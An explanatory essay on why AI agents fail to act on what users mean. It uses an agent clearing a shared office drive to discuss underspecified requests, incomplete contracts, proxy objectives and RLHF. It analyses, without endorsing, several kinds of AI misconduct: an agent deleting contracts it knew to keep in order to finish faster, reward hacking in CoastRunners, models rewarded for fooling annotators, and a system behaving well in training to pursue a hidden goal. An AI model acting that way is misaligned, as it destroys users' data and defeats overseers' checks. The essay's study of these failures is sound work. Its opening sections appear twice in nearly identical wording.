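# Getting general-purpose AI systems to do what their users mean: why it is hard, and whether modular and agentic designs help

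## What it means for an AI system to act on a person's intent

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained to handle open-ended tasks, including tasks its developer never listed in advance. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. People use such a model by describing the result they want in ordinary language. With most older software, the user instead chose a specific operation, such as deleting a word or drawing a line, and the program performed only that operation. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the newer style with the request "Write me a TODO app". The request does not specify the programming language, the platform or any of the app's features, so the system will decide whichever of these the user does not.

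A user's instruction can differ from their intent. The *instruction* is the words the user gives the system. The *intent* is the outcome the user wants and the limits they would insist on, whether or not the instruction mentions them.

Suppose an office manager tells an AI system with access to his company's shared storage, "Clear old files off the team drive so we stop hitting the storage limit." A new colleague given the same instruction would probably look around the drive first and perhaps ask a question or two, but would know without asking that signed contracts have to stay, even though the instruction doesn't mention them.

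### Agents, harnesses and modules

Freeing space on the drive takes more than advice. It takes an *agent*, a model that runs in a loop, uses tools and changes things outside the conversation. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the loop. The model receives the request and the material that comes with it, chooses a tool and fills in the tool's settings. The tool runs and its output goes back to the model, which then calls another tool, asks the user a question or finishes. On the team drive, the first call might list the folders, the next might sort the files by date, and a later one might move some of them. An agent that misreads the request may empty a folder before the user has read anything, whereas a chatbot that misreads it only produces an unhelpful paragraph that the user can ignore.

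The *harness* is the software around the model. It assembles the model's context (the text and data the model works from), runs its tools and manages its loop. As Anthropic, the developer of Claude, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. Some failures to act on intent begin in the harness. For example, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops part of the history. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. If the manager mentioned the contracts in a message that has since been dropped, even an excellent model cannot take that message into account.

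Usage of "harness" and "scaffold" is not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, addresses the confusion among practitioners. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms.

A *module* is a part of a system with its own task and a defined input and output. In a *modular design*, separate modules interpret the request, plan the work, act or check. The guardrail that She and her co-authors describe is a checking module. It sits between the model's proposed tool call and the tool, and it can block the call and ask the user to confirm. *Agentic architecture* is a wider term for the arrangement of models, harness, tools, memory and user contact through which an agent works. A single model in a loop has an agentic architecture even if its work isn't divided into modules.

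### Instruction, intent, preference and interest

An AI system could follow something other than the literal words of a request. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six candidates for what powerful AI in general should be aligned with, and raises an objection to each. His question is broader than whether a system has understood a request, but his distinctions show which questions are about understanding and which are not.

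An agent that follows *instructions* does what the person tells it to do, but it can take their words too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent that researchers had trained to maximise its score circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. On the team drive, an agent that took the request literally would remove every file past a certain age. If last month's video footage takes up most of the space, the drive will stay nearly full even though the agent obeyed the first half of the request.

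An agent that follows *expressed intentions* does what the person means, which can differ from what the person literally says. Gabriel calls this difference the "instruction-intention gap", and he suspects that closing it may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning. For example, an agent has to know something about why offices keep contracts to see why one from 2019 is not an "old file" in the manager's sense. Intentions can also be irrational, misinformed, harmful or unfinished. On the last point, Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who sees intentions as parts of larger plans that people leave partial and fill in later. The manager, for instance, may not have formed a view about photographs from the 2018 office party.

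*Revealed preferences* are the preferences that a person's behaviour shows. An agent could infer what the manager cares about from the files he opens. But many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and nobody can choose among them without making assumptions about how rational people are. If the manager has not opened the contracts folder in two years, he may not care about contracts, or he may be keeping them in case of a dispute. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want in rare situations, including, as Gabriel notes, emergencies, where the stakes can be high. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". Adaptive preferences are those of people who have come to want only what they have learned to expect.

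*Informed preferences* are what the person would want if he were rational and had the relevant facts. If the manager had known that an auditor was coming, he would have wanted the invoices left alone. Acting on informed preferences is difficult because the agent must correct the preferences it observes and cannot confirm the correction by observation. *Interest*, or well-being, is what is objectively best for the person. The company might do better to buy more storage and stop tidying, but an agent that bought the storage would be acting on its own judgement of the company's interest and against what the manager asked for. Gabriel's last candidate is *values*, what the agent morally ought to do. He favours it, partly because it includes the claims of other people, such as a colleague whose only copy of a personal document is on the drive.

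Intent, as defined above, includes more than the user's instruction but less than everything in the user's interest. The line between intent and informed preference is unclear, because "limits the user would insist on" includes limits the user would recognise only when somebody raised them. I do not think any definition can make that line clear, and dropping the clause about limits would make the definition worse, since the manager who forgot to mention contracts plainly does not intend to lose them.

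## What it means for an AI system to act on a person's intent

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained for open-ended tasks, including tasks its developer never listed in advance. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Users describe the result they want in ordinary language. With most older software, the user instead chose an operation, such as deleting a word or drawing a line, and the program performed it. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the newer style with the request "Write me a TODO app", which leaves out the programming language, the platform and the app's features. The system will decide these details if the user does not.

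An *instruction* is the words a user gives the system. The user's *intent* is the outcome they want and the limits they would insist on, whether or not the instruction mentions them.

An office manager might give an AI system with access to his company's shared storage this instruction: "Clear old files off the team drive so we stop hitting the storage limit." A new colleague given the same instruction would probably look around the drive first, perhaps ask a question or two, and would know without asking that signed contracts have to stay, even though the instruction doesn't mention them.

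### Agents, harnesses and modules

Freeing space on the drive requires an *agent*, which is a model that runs in a loop, uses tools and changes things outside the conversation. She, Liang and Kang (2026) describe the loop in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*. The model receives the request and its context, chooses a tool and fills in the tool's settings. The tool runs and returns its output to the model, which then calls another tool, asks the user a question or finishes. On the team drive, the first call might list the folders, and a later one might move some of the files. If a chatbot misreads a request, the user can ignore its unhelpful reply, but an agent that misreads one may empty a folder before the user has read anything.

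The *harness* is the software around the model. It assembles the model's context (the text and data the model works from), runs its tools and manages its loop. Anthropic, which develops Claude, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and model together. Some failures to act on intent begin in the harness. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops part of the history. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. If the manager mentioned the contracts in a message that has since been dropped, even an excellent model cannot take that message into account.

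The usage of terms such as "harness" and "scaffold" is not settled. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a glossary that addresses the confusion among practitioners, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms.

A *module* is a part of a system with its own task and a defined input and output. In a *modular design*, separate modules interpret the request, plan the work, act or check. The guardrail that She and colleagues describe is a checking module. It sits between the model's proposed tool call and the tool, and it can block the call and ask the user to confirm. *Agentic architecture* is a broader term for the whole arrangement of models, harness, tools, memory and user contact through which an agent works. A single model in a loop has an agentic architecture even if its work isn't divided into modules.

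### Instruction, intent, preference and interest

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow and weighs the difficulties of each. He asks what AI should be aligned with, which is a broader question than whether a system has understood a request, but his distinctions help show where the narrower question ends.

An agent that follows *instructions* does what the person tells it to do. The problem is that it takes the instructions literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent that researchers had trained to maximise its score went round in circles, scoring highly, and never finished the race. On the team drive, a literal agent would remove every file past a certain age. If last month's video footage takes up most of the space, the agent will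 have obeyed the first half of the sentence, but the drive will still be nearly full.

An agent that follows *expressed intentions* does what the person means. Gabriel calls the difference between what a person says and what they mean the "instruction-intention gap". He thinks that closing it may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning. For example, an agent has to know why offices keep contracts to understand why the manager wouldn't count one from 2019 as an "old file". Intentions can also be irrational, misinformed, harmful or unfinished. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whom Gabriel cites, holds that intentions belong to larger plans that people leave partial and fill in later. The manager, for example, may have no view about the photographs from the 2018 office party.

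*Revealed preferences* are those that a person's behaviour shows. An agent could study which files the manager opens and infer what he cares about, but many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. If he has not opened the contracts folder in two years, he may not care about contracts, or he may be keeping them in case of a dispute. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want in rare situations, such as emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants (2024)* adds that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive", where "adaptive" means that people who have had little come to want little.

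*Informed preferences* are what the person would want if he were rational and had the relevant facts. If the manager had known that an auditor was coming, he would have wanted the invoices left alone. To act on informed preferences, the agent has to correct the preferences it observes, and it cannot infer the correction from his behaviour. *Interest*, or well-being, is what is objectively best for the person. Perhaps the manager would be better off with a larger storage plan and no tidying at all, but an agent that bought one would be replacing his request with its own judgement. The sixth candidate is *values*, what the agent morally ought to do. Gabriel favours it, partly because it can account for the claims of other people, such as a colleague whose only copy of a personal document is on the drive.

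Intent, as defined above, is broader than the instruction and narrower than the person's interest. It is hard to separate cleanly from informed preference, because the limits a user "would insist on" include some that he would recognise only when somebody raised them. Dropping the "would insist on" clause would make the definition neater but worse, because a manager who forgot to mention contracts plainly does not intend to lose them.

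*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and behaviour it wants from Claude, makes similar distinctions between a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and "background desiderata", which are standards the user might never think to mention. Claude should read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content. Reading too much into a request is also a failure to act on intent. An agent that reorganised the whole team drive because it assumed the manager really wanted order would have misjudged him as badly as one that deleted files by date.

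### Goal, context and constraint

A request is *underspecified* when, taken with its context, it leaves open more than one materially different course of action. The difference must be material because almost every request leaves some details open, and the manager does not care which folder the agent opens first. One group of researchers distinguishes underspecification from ambiguity, which they treat as a property of language. The phrase "the team drive" might fit two drives, but if the agent can reach only one of them, the context settles which one is meant. Similarly, a written company policy on old files could make the manager's sentence specific enough for an agent that has the policy in its context.

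What the user leaves open can concern three things. The *goal* is the result the user wants. The *context* is the inputs and surroundings that the request concerns. A *constraint* is something the agent may not do on the way. Each may be *ambiguous*, stated in a way that allows several readings, or *missing*, not stated at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, test agents on all six combinations. The manager's request has gaps of nearly every kind:

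| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Clear off" could mean delete, compress or move to an archive | How much free space is enough, and for how long |
| Context | "Old" could refer to the date of creation, of the last change or of the last opening | Which folders colleagues still use; whether the recycle bin counts towards the limit |
| Constraint | None as it stands; "leave anything important" would have been one | All of them |

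At least six constraints are missing. The agent should keep signed contracts, delete nothing permanently, and leave alone the files that colleagues are working on. It should also keep the company's documents in the company's own storage, not change who can open what, and ask before spending money. The manager would immediately agree to all of them, and would probably find it odd to have to write them out.

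The gaps also interact, since a missing fact about the context can put the goal in conflict with a constraint. If the recycle bin counts towards the limit, moving files there complies with the ban on permanent deletion but frees no space. The agent then has to find another option, such as archiving the files, or go back to the manager.

A system does not need to ask about every gap in a request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agentic work as a setting where the model should fill in details on its own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Naming the archive folder is such a detail, but deciding what counts as old is harder to treat as one when it determines which files disappear.

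### Four ways the result can be wrong

Suppose that a week later a signed contract is missing from the drive. At least four different histories could lie behind the loss.

The system may have misread "old files" as including contracts, so its plan treated every file older than three years as removable. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

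The system may instead have understood the request and disregarded part of it. In that case, its plan listed "keep signed contracts", but it removed them anyway because that was the quickest way to get under the limit. "Understood" here means that the system had a correct version of the requirement available when it chose an action that violated it. The word need not imply anything about an inner life.

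In a third history, the agent makes an ordinary error. The plan excluded the contracts, and the agent wrote a script to skip any folder named "Contracts", but the script did not skip a folder named "Contracts_2019". OpenAI calls such cases "execution errors", where the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out.

Finally, the user may have changed his mind. On Monday the manager said that contracts with former clients could be removed, and on Friday he wanted one back. The agent did not misread him when it removed that contract on Monday. Under the *Model Spec*, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one from the same level of authority, so an agent still at work on Friday should follow the new wish.

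Strictly, only the first of these four cases is a misunderstanding. Asking the manager a question might have prevented it, but would not have fixed the script. The missing file looks the same in all four cases, so telling them apart requires a record of the instructions, the plan and the actions.

Many studies and policies do not separate misunderstanding from other failures. OpenAI lists misunderstanding under "misaligned goals", along with misalignment proper and deception by a third party. She and colleagues use "misalignment" for three faults: choosing the wrong tool, giving the right tool unsupported settings, and settling on one reading of an underspecified request without justification. In their first example, a user asks the agent to request $30 from someone, and the agent proposes to send that person money. We cannot tell from the tool call whether the agent misread the request or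 understood it and chose the wrong tool. The third fault is close to misunderstanding, but an agent that correctly guesses what the user meant still commits it if the context supports more than one reading.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users (2026)*, an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, separates failures to carry out what the developer explicitly said from failures to infer what the developer meant beyond the literal words. The first category can still include misread instructions, disregarded instructions and plain errors. The analysis also counts a breakdown only when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back in the conversation. Problems that developers quietly fix in the code themselves are not counted, while a change of mind can look like a correction. A fall in "misalignment" on this kind of measure is therefore weak evidence that systems understand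 people better.

### Stating the outcome, controlling the process, judging the result

The four histories concern what went wrong within one piece of work. Terry and colleagues instead examine the exchange between person and system, and identify three places where the two must align. They build on the psychologist Don Norman's account of ordinary interfaces, in which a user must first work out how to express a goal to the machine and then work out what state the machine is in.

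*Specification alignment* is agreement on what the system should do. Asked to "Write a TODO app", a coding assistant might reply that it will write one in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items. The user can then object before any code exists. In the team drive example, the agent would state which files it regards as old and where it proposes to put them. Such a statement can come before, during or after the work. Terry and colleagues accept that acting first is sometimes efficient, because a user may find it easier to edit a nearly correct result than to perfect a description. They want the user to check the plan first when actions are costly, raise safety concerns or cannot be undone.

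*Process alignment* is agreement on how the system reaches the outcome, and it includes the user's ability to watch and steer. The manager might want to approve each folder in turn or stop the agent halfway. This control can be hard to provide because a system may work in steps quite unlike a person's. For example, some image generators start from random noise, so a painter would find little in the process that he recognises as a brushstroke to correct.

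*Evaluation alignment* concerns whether users can verify and understand what the system has produced. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone (2026)* points out that a model can therefore give correct answers and still fail on this measure if its users cannot check them.

The boundaries are not sharp. "Delete nothing permanently" restricts the process, but it is also part of what the manager wants, which is to be able to get files back. Terry and colleagues also largely confine themselves to one user and one AI system, as Gabriel does for most of his comparison, whereas a team drive has many users and only one of them gave the instruction. Still, the manager is worst off in their third place. He can check the free space on the storage meter in a second, but to discover that a contract is gone, he would have to compare two lists of several thousand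 files or wait until somebody needs it.

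## Why intent cannot be written down in full beforehand

The office manager could try to protect his contracts by defining "old" in his request, listing the folders that must stay and specifying what the agent may do with everything else. Economists, legal scholars and AI researchers have given several reasons to think he would never finish writing such a request. The reasons differ in strength, and the number of possible readings is weaker evidence than it seems.

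### Counting the readings

Suppose his original request leaves ten yes/no details open. May the agent delete files as well as move them? May it empty the recycle bin? May it use storage outside the company? Is a file's age counted from when it was last changed, rather than last opened? Should the agent keep contracts, and should it keep invoices? Should it clear videos, and should it clear the photographs from the 2018 party? May it touch the folders of people who have left? Must it warn colleagues first?

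Each detail doubles the number of readings, so ten of them give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Context removes most of these. A company retention policy could settle deletion, contracts, invoices and the folders of former staff. The IT rules could cover outside storage and warnings to colleagues. A storage report showing that video fills most of the drive would settle what to do about video. With those seven details settled, only the recycle bin, the meaning of "old" and the photographs remain open, which leaves 2³ = 8 readings.

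Choosing among the 1,024 descriptions is easier than it sounds, because the manager can pick one out by answering ten questions, which would take a minute on a form. Some readings also lead to the same actions. If the drive holds no party photographs, the question about them makes no difference.

The number of unspecified details matters more when the agent guesses. If there are ten, and it has an independent 90% chance of guessing each one correctly, it gets them all right about 35% of the time. With only three, it gets them all right about 73% of the time, so it still departs from the manager's wishes in more than a quarter of cases.

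Real requests also don't list the details they leave open. She and her colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it, notifying the user or asking for confirmation. Someone has to notice these options before anyone can count them. The ten questions about the drive came from thinking about offices in general, and nobody may think of an eleventh, such as whether an auditor is due, until the invoices are gone.

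### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem to one that economists and legal scholars have studied for decades. An employer who wants a worker to do exactly as he wishes would ideally write a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. People can rarely write one. Even a simple agreement like "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

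Contracts stay incomplete partly because people cannot foresee every circumstance, and partly because thinking through and drafting more terms takes more effort than it seems worth. Some conditions are also impossible to describe unambiguously or to prove to a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find the same obstacles in the design of a *reward function*, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour. Designers overlook situations, run short of engineering time, and want things that nobody yet knows how to make a system learn. The resulting errors are, in their words, "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Similarly, the manager has forgotten the auditor, will not spend an hour describing a ten-minute job, and cannot turn "keep anything important" into a rule that a program could check.

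Contracts between people nevertheless work well enough for most purposes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract covers only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows the contract has implied terms, which come from shared norms and, if there is a dispute, from courts. She also expects a penalty for ignoring them, such as a deduction from her wages, a bad reputation or embarrassment.

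Unlike the mover, the robot cannot predict what other people would condemn, and it has no reason to give such a prediction weight. A rule about vases would not be enough. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, the mover should probably let the vase break, unless the patients regard it as sacred and believe that breaking it will harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can work out a community's norms in the situation at hand and count a likely violation against an action. They think it is as hopeless for developers to build in the norms directly as it is to write a complete contract.

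Their argument dates from 2018 and mostly concerns systems that learn from a reward function. A present-day language model has been trained on a great deal of text about offices and can often supply the implied term about contracts. But unlike a mover, it has no wages or reputation to lose, so any restraint has to come from its training or from the software around it. Courts are also less help. The prospect of paying damages makes a mover careful, whereas an agent can empty a folder before anybody has ruled on what "old" meant, and the company bears the loss. The comparison suggests that complete descriptions are usually out of reach, but incomplete ones can work as long as something fills the gaps in time.

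Economists have also studied employers who reward only part of what they want. Holmstrom and Milgrom, whose work Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply to AI, showed that when rewarding measurable work draws effort away from work that can't be measured, an employer may do better to weaken the reward. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. Similarly, free space on a drive is much easier to measure than the value of the files on it.

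### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes mathematically what happens when a system pursues an incomplete objective as far as it can. In the model, the state of the world, *s*, has *L* attributes, and the person's utility, *U*(*s*), rises with each one. A constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. *C* also rises with each attribute, so once the constraint binds, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

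The person gives the system a *proxy*, an objective that covers only *J* of the *L* attributes. The system then changes the world continuously, within the constraint, and pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value. The person knows nothing else about how the system will behave.

An example with two attributes is enough to show the effect. Let *x* be the free space on the team drive and *y* be how well people can still get the files they need. The manager's utility is *x* + *y*. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 10, so each further point of either attribute uses up twice as much of the limit of 10 as the point before. The manager asks only for free space, so the proxy is *x*.

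| Stage | Free space (*x*) | Needed files (*y*) | Manager's utility (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Best for the manager | 2.32 | 2.32 | 4.64 |
| Agent continues | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Agent continues | 3.17 | 0.00 | 3.17 |
| Floor of *y* at −10 | 3.32 | −10.00 | −6.68 |

At first the agent helps, because the drive was nearly full and losing a few files matters little. After the second row, it does more harm than good. Between the last two rows, it gives up ten points of *y* to gain 0.15 points of *x*, and by its own measure it is still improving. If the floor were −100, the manager would end at about −97.

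Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the process settles in a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable.

The second result gives the exact condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* to the person must be *compact*, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that the person's utility eventually falls to any given *u*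 or below, whichever attributes the proxy covers. When it fails, a system can push at least one proxy to the maximum while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

The drive example meets the condition because the trade-off gets steadily worse. If the constraint were *x* + *y* ≤ 10 instead, the agent could keep trading needed files for space one for one indefinitely, and the manager's utility would stay at 10 once the agent reached the limit. That is an odd way to value files, but it shows that an omission does no harm by itself.

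The floor matters just as much, because if a backup kept *y* from falling below 1, the agent would stop in the third row and leave the manager as well off as he was at the start. The result also depends on the agent pursuing the proxy to the end. If the manager asks for a fixed amount of free space and the agent stops once *x* reaches 2, the manager is better off than before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two further remedies. The first is for the system to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for the person. But the system must then protect many things that nobody has written down. The second is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case, this guarantees nothing better than switching the system off at once, because the system might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the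 proxy. Revision is more promising if the system is *efficient*, meaning roughly that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as its gains in the proxy require.

With an efficient system, the person should choose a proxy that includes the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the change in utility per unit of the constraint used. At the start of the example, a small unit used for free space adds four times as much utility as one used for needed files, so the manager is right to ask for space. In the second row the two are equal, and he should stop the agent. The guarantee holds only if the agent makes only small changes between his checks, which is a demanding condition for software that can move thousands of files while he is away.

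In the model, the proxy is also the system's only connection to what the person wants. This fits a system that maximises a numerical score better than it fits an agent that interprets "clear old files" using knowledge of what offices are like. The theorem is therefore a warning about optimising a fixed, incomplete objective, including one that a developer uses in training, but it does not predict that an agent with a short request will delete everything the request leaves out.

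### Tasks nobody listed

The developer of the box-moving robot could visit the room and look for vases, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether the next user wants a storage drive cleared, a wedding speech or help with a tax form. General rules such as "avoid changes that cannot be undone" help, but what they require depends on the task. Writing a wedding speech involves no files to back up, and the manager may well want some files permanently deleted.

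The user's preferences may also be incomplete. If the manager saw a list of the largest files, he might realise that the old video footage would be useful for training new staff. He did not have that preference when he wrote the request. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar practice in contracting, where people who expect to learn more later deliberately leave terms open and plan to renegotiate. A complete contract might be possible in such cases, but it would fix decisions before anyone had the information to make them well. They see the same choice in AI. A designer can work out a fuller reward now or wait to learn more, but a designer who waits has to weigh what the system might do in the meantime.

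More than one person may also have a say. Suppose three colleagues share the drive and rank three options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Delete | Archive | Buy storage |
| Ben | Archive | Buy storage | Delete |
| Chloe | Buy storage | Delete | Archive |

Two of the three colleagues prefer deleting to archiving, two prefer archiving to buying storage, and two prefer buying storage to deleting. Whatever the agent does, a majority would have preferred another option. A perfect record of what each colleague wants would not remove the conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen that no coherent ranking for a group can rest only on its members' assessments of their own good, so somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with it.

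Many offices avoid the problem because one person has authority over the drive. The conflict still arises when the agent serves several people of equal standing, or when its instructions affect people who cannot instruct it. The difficulty then is deciding whose wishes count, which can arise even if the agent has understood all three colleagues perfectly.

Generality also helps the system fill gaps in requests. Unlike the box-moving robot, a model trained on text about offices, weddings and taxes has information about all of them to draw on.

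### What language models already know

If someone asks a current language model which files an office should keep when tidying a shared drive, the answer will very probably include contracts. This raises a serious objection to much of the argument so far. If the model can already fill in most of what people leave unsaid, perhaps nobody needs to write it down, and specification is no longer the hard part.

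The best-known version of the objection concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have long argued that advanced AI will be very difficult to align with human values. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes someone who wants his mother rescued from a building but wishes for her to be far from its centre. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out of the building. In a 2017 talk, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

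Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He separated the task of producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the task of making an AI system care about what the function recommends. He thought MIRI had presented both as hard and that GPT-4 had brought the first within reach. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally followed his intent when it differed from his literal words. Anyone could also ask it whether an outcome was good and read the reply, whereas a system that understood human values only privately might lie about them or stay silent.

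Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a highly intelligent system to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his comment on the post, he distinguished getting something into an AI's "predictive model" from getting it into the AI's preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the preferences, using methods that are already unreliable. He later added a note to the 2007 essay making the same point and saying that the essay's central example was never about AI. Barnett answered that his claim was about a function that people could consult and use, and that he had not accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people.

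Another critic in the thread objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Defenders of Barnett's position pointed out that a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas developers can build a language model into the system making the decision. The comparison fails at least for the team drive, because an agent can consult a model about every folder, while no manager would make several hundred phone calls.

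The more substantial disagreement was over whether training can shape preferences as reliably as it shapes knowledge. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, since a system that reasons badly about one subject will tend to fail at others. He saw no such effect for bad preferences, because a system can predict the economy very well without caring about anyone's welfare. A commenter called 1a3orn replied that developers decide what training penalises, so if half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct just as it does factual errors. Bensinger answered that a system with an unrelated goal could behave well throughout training because it believed that good behaviour served that goal, which would leave training with nothing to penalise.

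Neither side had a test that could settle this for the far more capable systems that worried MIRI. The behaviour of existing models is more relevant to ordinary requests, and Barnett based his claim on it when he looked back a year later. He wrote that language models usually follow instructions as users mean them, and that the older picture of a machine rigidly pursuing a flawed goal describes them poorly. He also conceded that careless wording in the original post had invited misreadings.

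Barnett is largely right about ordinary knowledge. It would now be surprising if an agent removed every contract because nobody had told it that contracts matter, much more surprising than a similar failure by the box-moving robot. But his evidence is informal, and "usually" covers a wide range of success rates. It includes an agent that does what the manager means 19 times out of 20, yet he would not let that agent work on the signed contracts without a backup. Controlled tests also show that agents often guess when a request is unclear.

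An agent can also know what someone means and still not act on it. The agent that listed "keep signed contracts" in its plan removed them anyway, and a better description of offices would not have stopped it. Such a failure does not require a hidden goal of the kind Bensinger describes, since an agent may give too much weight to finishing the task.

The agent can get other facts only from the user or from records it can reach. General knowledge includes the fact that companies often keep footage of client interviews, but not that the manager promised one particular client last week to keep hers. If he made the promise by phone and wrote nothing down, no file on the drive records it, and even perfect knowledge of ethics and English would not reveal it.

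## Training a model to infer what users mean

A language model trained on text about offices can usually predict that the manager wants his contracts kept. The developer also has to get the model to act on such predictions for users and tasks the developer will never see. Developers do this mostly through further training.

Developers usually start with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers that people have written. They then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the model learns from people's judgements of its own answers. Researchers have also proposed methods that keep the system uncertain about the goal, and companies publish documents that describe how their models should interpret requests. Each method gives the developer different evidence of what people want, but each also loses some information about it.

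### Learning from ratings

In RLHF, an annotator typically sees a request with two candidate answers and picks the better one. The developer observes the choice but not the reasons for it. To turn many such choices into a training signal, the developer fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, *r*. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

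Suppose annotators compare two replies to the manager's request, one offering to archive the old files (A) and one offering to delete them (B). If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, it predicts that 73% of annotators will choose A. If 80% actually do, fitting the model widens the gap between the scores from 1 to about 1.39, which makes the prediction match the data. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

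The scores describe the annotators as a group. If 60% of them want archiving and 40% want deletion, archiving scores about 0.41 higher than deletion, and training pushes the model towards archiving for everybody. The gap would be the same if every annotator leaned only slightly towards archiving. The developer therefore can't tell from the scores whether people disagree, which would be a reason to ask each user, or whether they all have only a weak preference.

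Annotators can also judge an answer wrongly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that RLHF rewards a model for fooling annotators. If an agent reports that the team drive is tidy, an annotator who sees only the report may rate it highly even if the agent deleted the contracts.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that rating single answers discourages questions. Suppose the right outcome is worth 10 points to the manager, the wrong one is worth nothing, and answering a question takes away 1 point for his time. If the agent archives the files at once and has a 60% chance of being right, the result is worth 6 points on average. If it asks first, the result is worth 9. But an annotator who rates only the next message compares a finished plan with a question that has not yet freed any space. If she gives the plan 6 and the question 4, training favours the plan.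 An annotator who thinks ahead might rate the question higher, but the procedure doesn't require her to.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

RLHF fits a score to people's choices and then trains the model to pursue that score as though it were the goal. A developer could instead treat a stated objective as evidence about the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She considers only grass and dirt when writing the reward function, so the value it gives to lava is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight into any lava it encounters.

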